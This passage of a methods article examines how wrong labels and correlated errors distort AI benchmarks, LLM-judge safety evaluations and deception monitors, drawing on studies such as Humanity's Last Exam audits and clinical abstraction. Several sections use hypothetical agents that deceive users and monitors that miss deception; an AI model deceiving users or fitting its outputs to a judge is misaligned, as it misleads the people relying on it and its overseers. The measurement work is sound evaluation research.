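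The format of the question matters too. Of 79 science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong in multiple-choice form, but ten that every model got wrong without the options. When options are given, at least one model in a large panel tends to guess correctly, but one lucky guess seldom changes a majority vote.

### Choosing a checker from another family

Teams often try to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged true-or-false claims. They obtained many of the verdicts with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that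 share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was so small because, under the formula, the number of shared errors depends on accuracy as well as correlation. If the laboratory's two related models each erred on 5% of transcripts, with a correlation of 0.36, they would share about 20 errors. Replacing one with an equally accurate but unrelated checker, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 15. If the unrelated checker erred on 10% of transcripts, it would share 22 errors with the remaining model. The laboratory should therefore measure a checker's accuracy on its own transcripts before choosing it because it is unrelated.

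Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share some errors. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. In their tests on written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method alone could prove that at least 11% were. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

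### Models scored against their own labels

Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. In the earlier example, 97 wrong labels made a monitor that judged 90% of transcripts correctly appear 82% accurate. An equally accurate monitor built on the labelling model might repeat 60 of those 97 mistakes and appear 92% accurate. Even an unrelated monitor with a true accuracy of 95% would score only 86%.

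Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Silencer*, where seven models wrote tests and then took their own and one another's. Models scored higher relative to the other models on tests they had written themselves than on human-written tests. The gain was about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding.

To find the cause of the bias, Yuan and colleagues kept a set of human-written questions and replaced only the labels with the model's own. Wrong labels that the model repeated when tested accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from familiar subjects and wording. To reduce the bias, they combined tests from several models and had each model recheck its labels against the others' answers, which raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83.

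A model can also favour itself when it grades free-text answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) treats this as separate from the bias that arises when a model writes the test. The evidence for self-preference in grading is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a set of health questions, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and a small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, while Llama models showed no strong preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed little bias either way. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference among its judges.

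A team therefore can't assume that a judge will overrate related models, and it can't apply the same correction to every judge. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pair of judge and model against trusted labels. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, the resulting scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. The scores understated the accuracy of stronger models, which are marked wrong whenever they answer correctly and the judge doesn't.

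### What 96.5% agreement can establish

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied a small model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. All their data came from one language model, Qwen3.8-27B. It wrote each message to fit a given option, then reread the message without being shown that option and picked one. They kept a message only if the two options matched.

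This screening removes slips but, as they point out, it doesn't remove errors that both passes share. Suppose each pass is wrong on 5% of messages, and whenever both are wrong they choose the same option. At the correlation of 0.80 that Chen measured for repeated answers, screening would reduce the share of wrong labels only from 5% to about 4.1%. If the errors were independent, the share would fall to about 0.3%.

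A model from another family then labelled the 1,065 test messages and agreed with the existing label on 96.5% of them. This shows that the labels are not arbitrary, and reviewers can read the 37 messages where the two labels differ. The disagreement doesn't show that 3.5% of the existing labels are wrong, because the outside model may have made some of the mistakes.

Nor does it show that the other 1,028 labels are right. If both sources err equally often and choose the same option whenever both are wrong, then:

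share on which they differ = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

If the errors are independent, 37 differences imply about 19 wrong labels. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the same 37 differences imply about 32 wrong labels, and at 0.8 they imply about 102. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, so we would need trusted labels for some of the messages to tell which case is closest to the truth.

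Screening also makes agreement easier to reach, because the test set excludes messages on which Qwen contradicted itself. Real customers' messages may be more ambiguous than those that remained, so Khan and Misri make no claims about human labels or real traffic.

They also found that wrong training labels lower accuracy more when they follow a pattern. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing the same share with the option that models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

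### Keeping the questions that models fail

Khan and Misri kept items on which the model agreed with the label. Builders of difficult benchmarks often do the opposite and keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This makes the test hard, but it also retains questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. Models fail all 50, along with 20% of the 950 sound questions, or 190. The team keeps 240 questions, and 50 of them (21%) have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the candidates. If e is the share of candidates with wrong keys and h is the share of sound questions that models fail, the formula is:

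share of kept questions with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e)h)

The problem gets worse as models improve. If models failed only 5% of the sound questions, 51% of the kept questions would have wrong keys. The formula assumes that models fail every question with a wrong key. But they would match a few wrong keys by making the same mistake as the question's author, and the filter would discard those questions.

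The filter does make the errors less work to find. An expert who solved the 240 kept questions without seeing the keys would find a wrong key in about one question in five, compared with one in 20 among the original candidates.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark made this way is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts were logged, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert reviewers. That is about 19%, close to the share in the example. The final set has 2,500 questions. In the first of two review rounds, reviewers did not have to check a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

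FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, later checked the chemistry and biology questions with its own agent and human experts. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people had made only five atoms of it, that it was probably a solid, and that published surveys didn't count it as part of the Earth's matter.

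In a review by the benchmark's makers, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting errors.

Error rates this high could occur even if the question writers were careful. If reviewers removed sound and faulty questions in equal proportion, wrong answer keys in only 3% to 5% of the 70,000 attempts would be enough. This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question and these subjects may not be typical.

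In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose the final version. This process produced 1,143 revised questions. They could not settle the other 689.

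A revision could repair the question or the explanation as well as the answer, so the 1,143 revisions do not mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. The scores of eight models rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the new version, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Part of the gain could come from shared errors, because the experts considered models' answers along with other evidence.

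According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the benchmark's makers removed the errors that the public had correctly reported by March 2025. They also listed the questions that a model answered correctly only when it could search, and from that list they removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. When a model's answer matches the answer key, that is evidence that the key is right, so removing these questions may have slightly raised the share of wrong keys among the rest.

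HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected version, draws on internal checks and outside experts. On its *Humanity's Last Exam* page, Scale Labs presents it as a replacement for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score that wrong keys keep them from exceeding. If 18% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 82%. HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve set. If "easy" means easy for models, the swap again selects questions that models fail, so the new questions need especially careful checking.

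### Errors inherited from older benchmarks

Many benchmarks reuse questions from earlier ones, including their errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* traced wrong labels in newer benchmarks to reasoning errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro. Some builders had generated many variants of one faulty question.

Two benchmarks with a common source therefore do not provide independent evidence. If a model scores well on both, it may have learned the same wrong answers. Adding reworded copies of items causes a similar problem within one dataset. If the laboratory rewrote each of its 1,000 transcripts in five ways and copied the labels, 97 wrong labels would become 485. The error rate would still be 9.7%, but the 5,000 items would contain only about as much independent information as the original 1,000.

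Correcting an original item does not correct its copies, so a team that reuses old items can record where each one came from and apply later corrections. It can also count all variants of one question as a single item when calculating a margin of error.

### Pairing people with models

People may make different mistakes from models, which would make them better partners for a model than a second model would be. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (*Who Fails Where?*, 2026) had a human research assistant and three small models extract 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The research assistant was right on 98.4% of fields and the best model on 86.0%.

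That model did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), but worse on free text (80.0%) and on fields with a fixed list of options (77.3%), where it had to interpret negations and match clinical terms. It rarely misinterpreted the medical content. A common mistake was to read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but fail to split it across three fields.

Li and colleagues conclude that people and models fail in complementary ways. Their evidence is encouraging but weak, because they did not count how often both were wrong on the same field or test whether the differences could be due to chance. The model also sometimes failed to split measurements, as people did, so they shared at least one kind of error. Since most fields have a fixed list of options, the model's accuracy by field type implies an overall accuracy of about 78%, not 86%, which suggests that the overall and by-type figures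 were calculated differently.

Pairing the assistant with the model would not work well even if their errors were fully independent. The assistant got about 145 of the study's 9,065 fields wrong. With independent errors, the model would share only about 20 of those mistakes. But the two would differ on about 1,370 fields, and the model would be wrong in nine out of ten of them. An adjudicator who was right 95% of the time would leave about 89 wrong fields in total. One who was right 90% of the time would leave about 157, which is worse than using the assistant's work alone.

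Pairing a person with a model therefore helps most when they are about equally accurate, as in the laboratory's earlier example, where each was wrong on about 10% of transcripts. The person also has to work without seeing the model's label, or the two sets of errors will no longer be independent.

The laboratory can measure the overlap between the person's errors and the model's on 200 transcripts with trusted labels. If each is wrong on about 20, both should be wrong on about two of the same transcripts when their errors are independent, and about nine when the correlation is 0.4.

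## How wrong labels change safety results

Checking will not remove every wrong label, and how much the remaining ones matter depends on what the laboratory wants to conclude. If 5% of labels are wrong, a test can still rank two monitors correctly as long as the errors don't favour one of them. But the same error rate can make a flawless monitor look useless if deception is rare.

### The highest score a flawless system can reach

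If a share e of the labels is wrong, a system that answers every item correctly scores 1 − e, because it loses a point for each wrong label. With 97 wrong labels among the laboratory's 1,000, a perfect monitor would score 90.3%. A monitor could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Correcting labels can raise the scores of good systems a great deal, as it did on MedCalc-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Wrong labels in safety datasets can also keep a good classifier's score low. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety classifiers. They kept the original label for 72.5% of the prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. If the new labels are right, a flawless classifier would score 72.5% against the old ones. The true maximum may be higher, because the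 researchers counted "uncertain" answers as harmful or safe and some of the changes are probably matters of opinion.

Differences between scores near the ceiling mean little, because wrong labels cause most of the remaining failures. They would cause about half of the apparent failures of a monitor that judges 90% of transcripts correctly, and about nine in ten for a monitor that judges 99% correctly. A developer who studied the more accurate monitor's failures to improve it would mostly be studying label errors.

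In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often hard images are mislabelled in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to a recent human relabelling, 11.1% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Among the images that all 66 of the study's main classifiers got wrong, 61% are mislabelled. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that a model got wrong, also contains many label errors. For 32% of the images it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers is correct, so a flawless classifier would score about 68% on that part.

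### Gaps between two systems

Suppose every yes/no label has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the item and whatever the systems do. A system with true accuracy A gains a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

apparent accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e)

The first e is the same for every system, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another:

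apparent gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

With 9.7% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.81, so the earlier monitors with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would appear 4 points apart instead of 5. If 30% of the labels were wrong, the gap would be 2 points. The factor is closer to 1 when there are more answers to choose from, because a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label. With four options and 9.7% of labels wrong at random, it would be 0.87.

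Random label errors keep the better system ahead on average but make its lead harder to detect. When both monitors judge the same transcripts, the errors shrink the measured gap between them but leave its chance variation about the same. To detect the gap with the same confidence, the laboratory would need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many transcripts, where e is the error rate. At an error rate of 9.7%, that is roughly 50% more.

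*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers many countries, tested how much labeling errors would change its rankings. Its researchers flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on the disagreements they had observed. The rankings hardly changed, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The researchers note that this does not rule out systematic bias.

Systematic bias is the greater danger to a ranking. Suppose agent A deceives its users in 2% of transcripts and agent B in 4%, and the laboratory's judge catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The judge would flag 6.7% of A's transcripts and 8.4% of B's, ranking them correctly. Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 7% of A's honest transcripts because A writes longer reports. It would then flag 8.7% of A's transcripts, making A look worse than B even though A is more honest.

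The order reverses whenever the extra false alarms outweigh the true gap:

(1 − A's true rate) × extra false-alarm rate on A > (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

When a behaviour is rare, the true gap between two agents may be only one or two percentage points, so a small difference in how the judge treats their writing can be enough to change which agent appears safer.

### Rankings after correction

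*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic study of label errors across widely used test sets. It covered ten sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, 3.3% of the labels in a set were wrong, and in ImageNet about 6% were. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the unflagged items.

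Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on either of the two image sets where Northcutt and colleagues tested this. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models tended to match the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the patterns in the errors. When the researchers increased the share of mislabelled images in the ImageNet test by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, which someone with only the original labels could not have known.

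In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked a random 100 of the 1,534 development questions in BIRD, which tests whether AI agents can turn a question into a database query. They found that 48 needed correction, then ran 16 agents on the original and corrected questions. Agents moved five places in the ranking on average, and some moved nine. CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first as its score went from 62% to 81%, while the agent in second place fell to eleventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

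SFT CodeS-15B, one of the agents that lost ground, had made the same mistake as the human annotators on two questions. Both had failed to tell the database to count each entry only once, so the agent gained points for this mistake under the original labels.

The size of the change in the agents' ranking is uncertain. With 100 questions, agents a few points apart can easily change places. Some corrections reworded the question, so the agents may also have answered differently the second time. But before the corrections, the 100 questions ranked the agents much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.85, so the small sample alone is unlikely to explain the change.

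Other recent studies found smaller shifts. When *BenchMarker* (2026) dropped badly written questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, models moved by up to two places in the rankings, more than when it dropped the same number of questions at random. Guo reports that rescoring the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard against the objects people had found in each picture also moved the top ten models by up to two places. In BIRD, by contrast, about half the items have errors, and many of those errors follow a pattern that some agents shared. A ranking is safest when errors are few compared with the gaps between systems and unrelated to how any system tends to answer.

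### When the behaviour is rare

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor if only 1% of transcripts are deceptive, so a laboratory would usually calculate the share of deceptive transcripts the monitor catches. Wrong labels can distort this share far more than they distort accuracy.

In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the problem for medical imaging. Hospitals increasingly use language models to turn radiologists' written reports into labels for evaluating diagnostic models. The researchers simulated 10,000 patients and varied the accuracy of the labels and the share of patients with the disease.

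When 10% of patients had the disease and the labeller's specificity was 90%, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. Among 10,000 patients, the labeller correctly marks the 1,000 who have the disease but also marks 900 of the 9,000 who do not. The perfect model flags only the 1,000, which is 52.6% of the 1,900 labelled positive. The paper's abstract attributes the 53% to a specificity of 95%, but the results section gives 90%, which matches the calculation above. A specificity of 95% would give an apparent sensitivity of 69%.

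For a perfect model, the apparent sensitivity equals the share of positive labels that are correct:

apparent sensitivity = prevalence × Se / [prevalence × Se + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp)]

Se and Sp are the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, and the denominator is the labeller's apparent rate. The table applies the formula to a perfect deception monitor, with a labeller that misses no deceptive transcripts.

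| Labeller's specificity | Apparent catch rate if 10% are deceptive | Apparent catch rate if 1% are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 9% |
| 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

At 1% prevalence and 95% specificity, the labeller marks "yes" on all ten deceptive transcripts in the laboratory's set of 1,000, and on about 50 honest ones. The perfect monitor flags the ten and appears to miss the 50. Its apparent catch rate would reach 90% only if the labeller made no more than about one mistake per 900 honest transcripts. Correcting the false "yes" labels would remove the whole distortion.

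These figures assume that the monitor's decisions are unrelated to the labeller's mistakes. A monitor that wrongly flags the same 50 honest transcripts as the labeller, and makes no other mistakes, would match every label. It would appear to catch 100% of deception with no false alarms, although five in six of its flags would be false. Scored against these labels, it would rank far above the perfect monitor.

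Chavoshi and colleagues also considered what happens when the model and the labeller make errors on the same patients. In their example, 30% of patients have the disease, the labeller is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and the diagnostic model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If the model and the labeller disagree as much as possible, the model appears to have a sensitivity of 61.8% and a specificity of 74.2%. If they agree as much as possible, the model looks better than it is. The paper's formula gives 91.2% and 89.4%, while a diagram in the paper shows 81.6% and 95.2%, apparently because it divides by the model's totals instead of the labeller's.

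### How LLM judges err on safety tests

A single agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge flags too much or too little as unsafe. Several recent studies compare judges' labels with human labels and count false alarms and misses separately.

*SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for getting models that process speech to refuse harmful requests. Annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing which model had produced them, whether it used the method, or what the judge had decided. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether agents become less safe when they can draw on memories of earlier tasks. A person labelled 855 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair written with memory and the other without. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, tests whether safeguards hold when users try to get round them.

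*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. The error rates below concern whether the agent did the task correctly, so they don't measure safety directly. They are still relevant because the judge, like the laboratory's, has to read a record of an agent's work.

| Study | Acceptable responses marked bad | Bad responses marked acceptable |
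|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* | 1.8% | 39.9% |

The three safety judges mostly raised false alarms, while the customer-service judge passed two in five of the episodes that people had marked as failures. None of the evaluators in that study beat a trivial baseline at judging whether agents had followed the company's policy, a question the human annotators also found hard.

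The direction can also depend on which model judges the responses. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, and ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also often blocked it from judging responses that violated rights, so a team that dropped responses without a verdict would have undercounted violations.

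False alarms overstate the danger, and they can also distort estimates of how much a safety method helps. *SARSteer* argues that its reported rates of harm are upper bounds and that, if anything, they understate how much its method helps. The second claim holds only if the judge raises false alarms about equally often with and without the method.

In the memory study, people found 9.7% of responses unsafe without memory and 20.7% with it, a rise of 11 points. The judge flagged 13.3% and 33.6%, a rise of 20 points. Memory did make these agents less safe, but the judge nearly doubled the measured effect because it wrongly flagged responses written with memory almost four times as often as those written without it. Of the 161 violations the judge attributed to memory, 80 were false.

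An LLM judge's error rate can differ widely between the models it judges. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared an LLM judge of hate speech with human labels for 100 texts from each of nine models. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 12.4% of the texts overall, but on 36% of those from OPT, 22% from Dolly, 17% from GPT-4 and an average of about 6% from the other six models. Most of the disagreements for OPT were harmless texts that the judge had marked as hate, so its labels would make OPT look more hateful than it is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges' accuracy on deliberately provoked responses was often near chance and depended on the model being judged. However, people had labelled only responses that another judge had already marked harmful.

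The MLCommons figures are another example of error rates that differ between sets of responses. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones should flag at least 37.9% of any mixture. But in the benchmark, only 11.1% of responses to ordinary prompts were rated unsafe, and 18.7% when users tried to get round the safeguards. The judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the separate set labelled by people, perhaps because that set contained more difficult cases. Using the error rates from the labelled set to correct the 18.7% figure with the Rogan-Gladen formula would give an impossible unsafe rate of about −42%.

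MLCommons warns against treating the absolute rates as precise. It grades systems relative to a reference system, which removes errors that affect all of them equally, but it acknowledges that the judge's errors may also vary with the length and format of responses. It has withheld each system's results for individual hazards until it can publish them with margins of error.

### How safety tests and their audits fail

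Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks suggests that these problems are widespread. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, so the arithmetic for yes/no labels applies to most of the field. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. In the rest, a wrong label on a mildly rude reply affects the score as much as one on a reply that could help someone commit a serious crime.

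A review of AI safety benchmarks found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. AIR 2024, for example, reports refusal rates without confidence intervals. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks and 68% test the model in a single exchange. Better labels would not help detect a danger that no item tests, such as deception that develops over a long task.

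Some researchers audit benchmarks by editing the items. A change of wording should leave a model's score alone, and a change of meaning should move it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied this method to five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded everything that went wrong in their own software. They describe five kinds of failure that a reader could not have noticed from the published numbers:

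- **Edits that never reached the test.** One type of edit changed a field that the scoring code did not read, so the "edited" questions on two benchmarks were identical to the originals.
- **Unreadable answers.** On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the other 56% wrong.
- **Scoring that did not follow the benchmark's design.** One model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The code had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice, so the model had shown almost the strongest possible preference for stereotypes.
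- **Wrong margins of error.** The calculation treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated.
- **A result with two opposite meanings.** On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's score did not move when the edits changed the people described. That could mean that the model was fair or that the test did not work.

The CrowS-Pairs fault is the extreme case of the formula for gaps. If every label is reversed, e is 1 and the factor 1 − 2e is −1, so the worst system ranks first. A reviewer who checked a random sample of even ten items would notice this, if they knew what the benchmark was meant to measure.

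Repairs can introduce new errors. While fixing one fault, Li and colleagues created another that made a model appear completely insensitive to rewording, and they found it only by inspecting the scorer's raw output. They recommend that auditors publish a record of each fault, how they found it and how much the result changed. They counted none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed, but none could have been, because they had not fully implemented two of their six checks. They also tested only two models, which is too few to show how common such faults are elsewhere.

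### Which errors matter for which decision

A laboratory deciding whether to release an agent should worry most about harmful behaviour that the judge marks as safe. When MLCommons chose a combination of judges for *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier safety benchmark, its main aims were to pass as few unsafe responses as possible and to get repeatable results.

An accurate overall rate is not enough for this decision, because missed deception and false flags can cancel out. Suppose a judge makes errors at the rates measured on the customer-service tasks, and 43 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. It would miss about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 17 honest ones. The reported rate would be correct, at 4.3%, but the staff who read the flagged transcripts would not see about two-fifths of the deceptive ones. If those included the most serious cases, the laboratory could release a dangerous agent.

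When a laboratory evaluates a monitor, honest transcripts mislabelled as dishonest make a good monitor look poor. The laboratory might then reject it or adjust it in a way that causes more false alarms. It is more dangerous to release a monitor that looks good because it misses the same dishonesty the labeller missed.

When a laboratory compares two systems, the danger is that the judge treats them differently, as with agents A and B. The laboratory should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each agent, as Fiedler recommends, and the people who label the samples should not know which agent wrote them. A judge tuned to miss very little, as a release decision requires, may be a poor choice for comparing systems if it raises many false alarms and their rate varies with writing style.

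**Tracking one system over time.** If the error rate stays constant, the measured change is smaller than the real one but in the same direction. Comparisons become unreliable when the test itself changes. In the MLCommons benchmark, attempts to get round safeguards raised the unsafe rate by 7.6 points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed, and MLCommons warns that the smaller increase is not direct evidence of safer models. If deception occurs in 1% of transcripts, a new judge whose specificity is one point lower would add about one false positive for every real case, even if the agent had not changed. The laboratory can separate changes in the judge from changes in the agent by running the new judge on the old transcripts.

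Keeping the same judge and labels avoids that problem, but developers may train their agents in ways that suit the judge, and a new agent may write in a style that the judge handles badly. Fixed labels also become less useful as systems approach the ceiling of 1 − e, and a monitor that scores above that ceiling has probably learned some of the labels' mistakes.

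## What clinical error rates imply for safety benchmarks

If a laboratory knew how many of its labels were wrong, it could work out which of its results to trust. Most dataset builders do not publish their label error rates, but error rates from clinical research can serve as a rough substitute until they do.

### An estimate from borrowed rates

The estimate starts with the share of labels that are wrong before checking. The low value is 3.04%, the error rate Garza and colleagues found in fields filled by trained, closely supervised staff in ACT NOW, the study of newborns. The high value is 6.57%, the pooled error rate for medical record abstraction in their review of older studies.

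The table shows the percentage of labels still wrong when reviewers catch 30%, 70% or 80% of the wrong labels they read. It applies the earlier formula for residual errors to both values and ignores overcorrection.

| What reviewers read | 3.0% start, catch 30% | 3.0% start, catch 70% | 3.0% start, catch 80% | 6.6% start, catch 30% | 6.6% start, catch 70% | 6.6% start, catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
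| Random 10% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Flagged labels (60% recall) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Every label | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Using the high starting rate instead of the low one slightly more than doubles every result. The catch rate has little effect when reviewers check a 10% sample, because they never see most of the errors. When they read everything, raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% cuts the remaining errors by more than two-thirds.

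The starting rate is also the least certain input. In the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled, abstraction error rates ranged from 0.7% to nearly 28%. A lab that can measure only one of these inputs should therefore measure its starting rate, unless it plans to have people read every label.

The low catch rate is plausible. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in AI-written medical notes, cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of such notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes, but some of its extra findings may have been false alarms.

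The 60% flag recall may be optimistic. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts data from published cancer trials and flags values when its AI agents disagree or another check cannot confirm them. It flagged 15.6% of the values, including 40% of the errors. With 40% recall and a 70% catch rate, the middle row of the table would become 2.2% and 4.7%. The paper's reported accuracy of 95.2% after review assumes that people correct every flagged error. If they corrected 70% of them, accuracy would be about 94.2%.

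Overcorrection changes the bottom row most. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the correct labels, reading every label would add almost two percentage points of new errors. The final error rate would be 2.9% from the low starting rate, barely better than no checking, and 3.8% from the high starting rate, about the same as reading only the flagged labels.

### Rates measured after checking

Two error rates from AI pipelines are higher than any in the table. Gartlehner and colleagues found errors in 9.0% of the data that a model had extracted and a person had verified. Ye and colleagues concluded that at least 27% of the test labels in MedCalc-Bench were probably wrong or impossible to compute, although judging by the physicians' answers, the figure may be nearer 22%.

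Both rates describe data that people had already checked, so they are comparable to the results in the table and cannot serve as starting rates. Multiplying 9.0% by 0.3 to account for reviewers catching 70% of errors would give 2.7%, but it would count the same corrections twice. Another round of checking would remove some of the remaining errors, but probably a smaller share than the first round did, since reviewers have already missed them once.

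### AI record abstraction in 2026

Newer studies give a better idea of how often a model is wrong before anyone checks its work. The most useful is *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), in which two Claude models answered questions for a cardiac registry from the unprocessed records of 25 patients. Two certified abstractors had independently answered the same questions before seeing any of the models' output, and then resolved their disagreements.

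Of the 4,214 answers, 9% were wrong, although the abstractors had agreed with each other about 98% of the time. This is the error rate before checking, unlike the 9.0% that Gartlehner and colleagues measured. If checking catches 70% of the errors in the labels reviewed, the 9% would fall to 8.4% after a 10% sample is checked, 5.2% after flagged labels are reviewed and 2.7% after a full reading.

Accuracy varied widely between questions. The models were right 96% of the time about whether patients had received a drug or had a particular event, but 62% of the time about when events had happened. They were always right about diabetes, but were right only 68% of the time about whether a patient had ever had a heart attack and 12% of the time about the reason for a visit to the catheter laboratory. They declined to answer only 1% of the time, despite instructions to decline when unsure. The figures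 for single questions are rough because each question covered at most 25 patients.

Timing was also a problem in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on the records of 5,939 patients. The best model found the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment about 55% of the time, and came within 30 days about 85% of the time. Some mismatches may not be mistakes, because the recorded date of a diagnosis can depend on which source a registrar uses.

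Lower figures come from studies with weaker checks. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians at a German hospital rejected 3.5% of the 7,326 values that an AI system had extracted for a lymphoma study. But the physicians saw each proposed value and the passages behind it, which may have led them to miss some errors. About 4.9% of the extracted values were wrong if the physicians caught 70% of the errors, and about 11.5% were wrong if they caught 30%.

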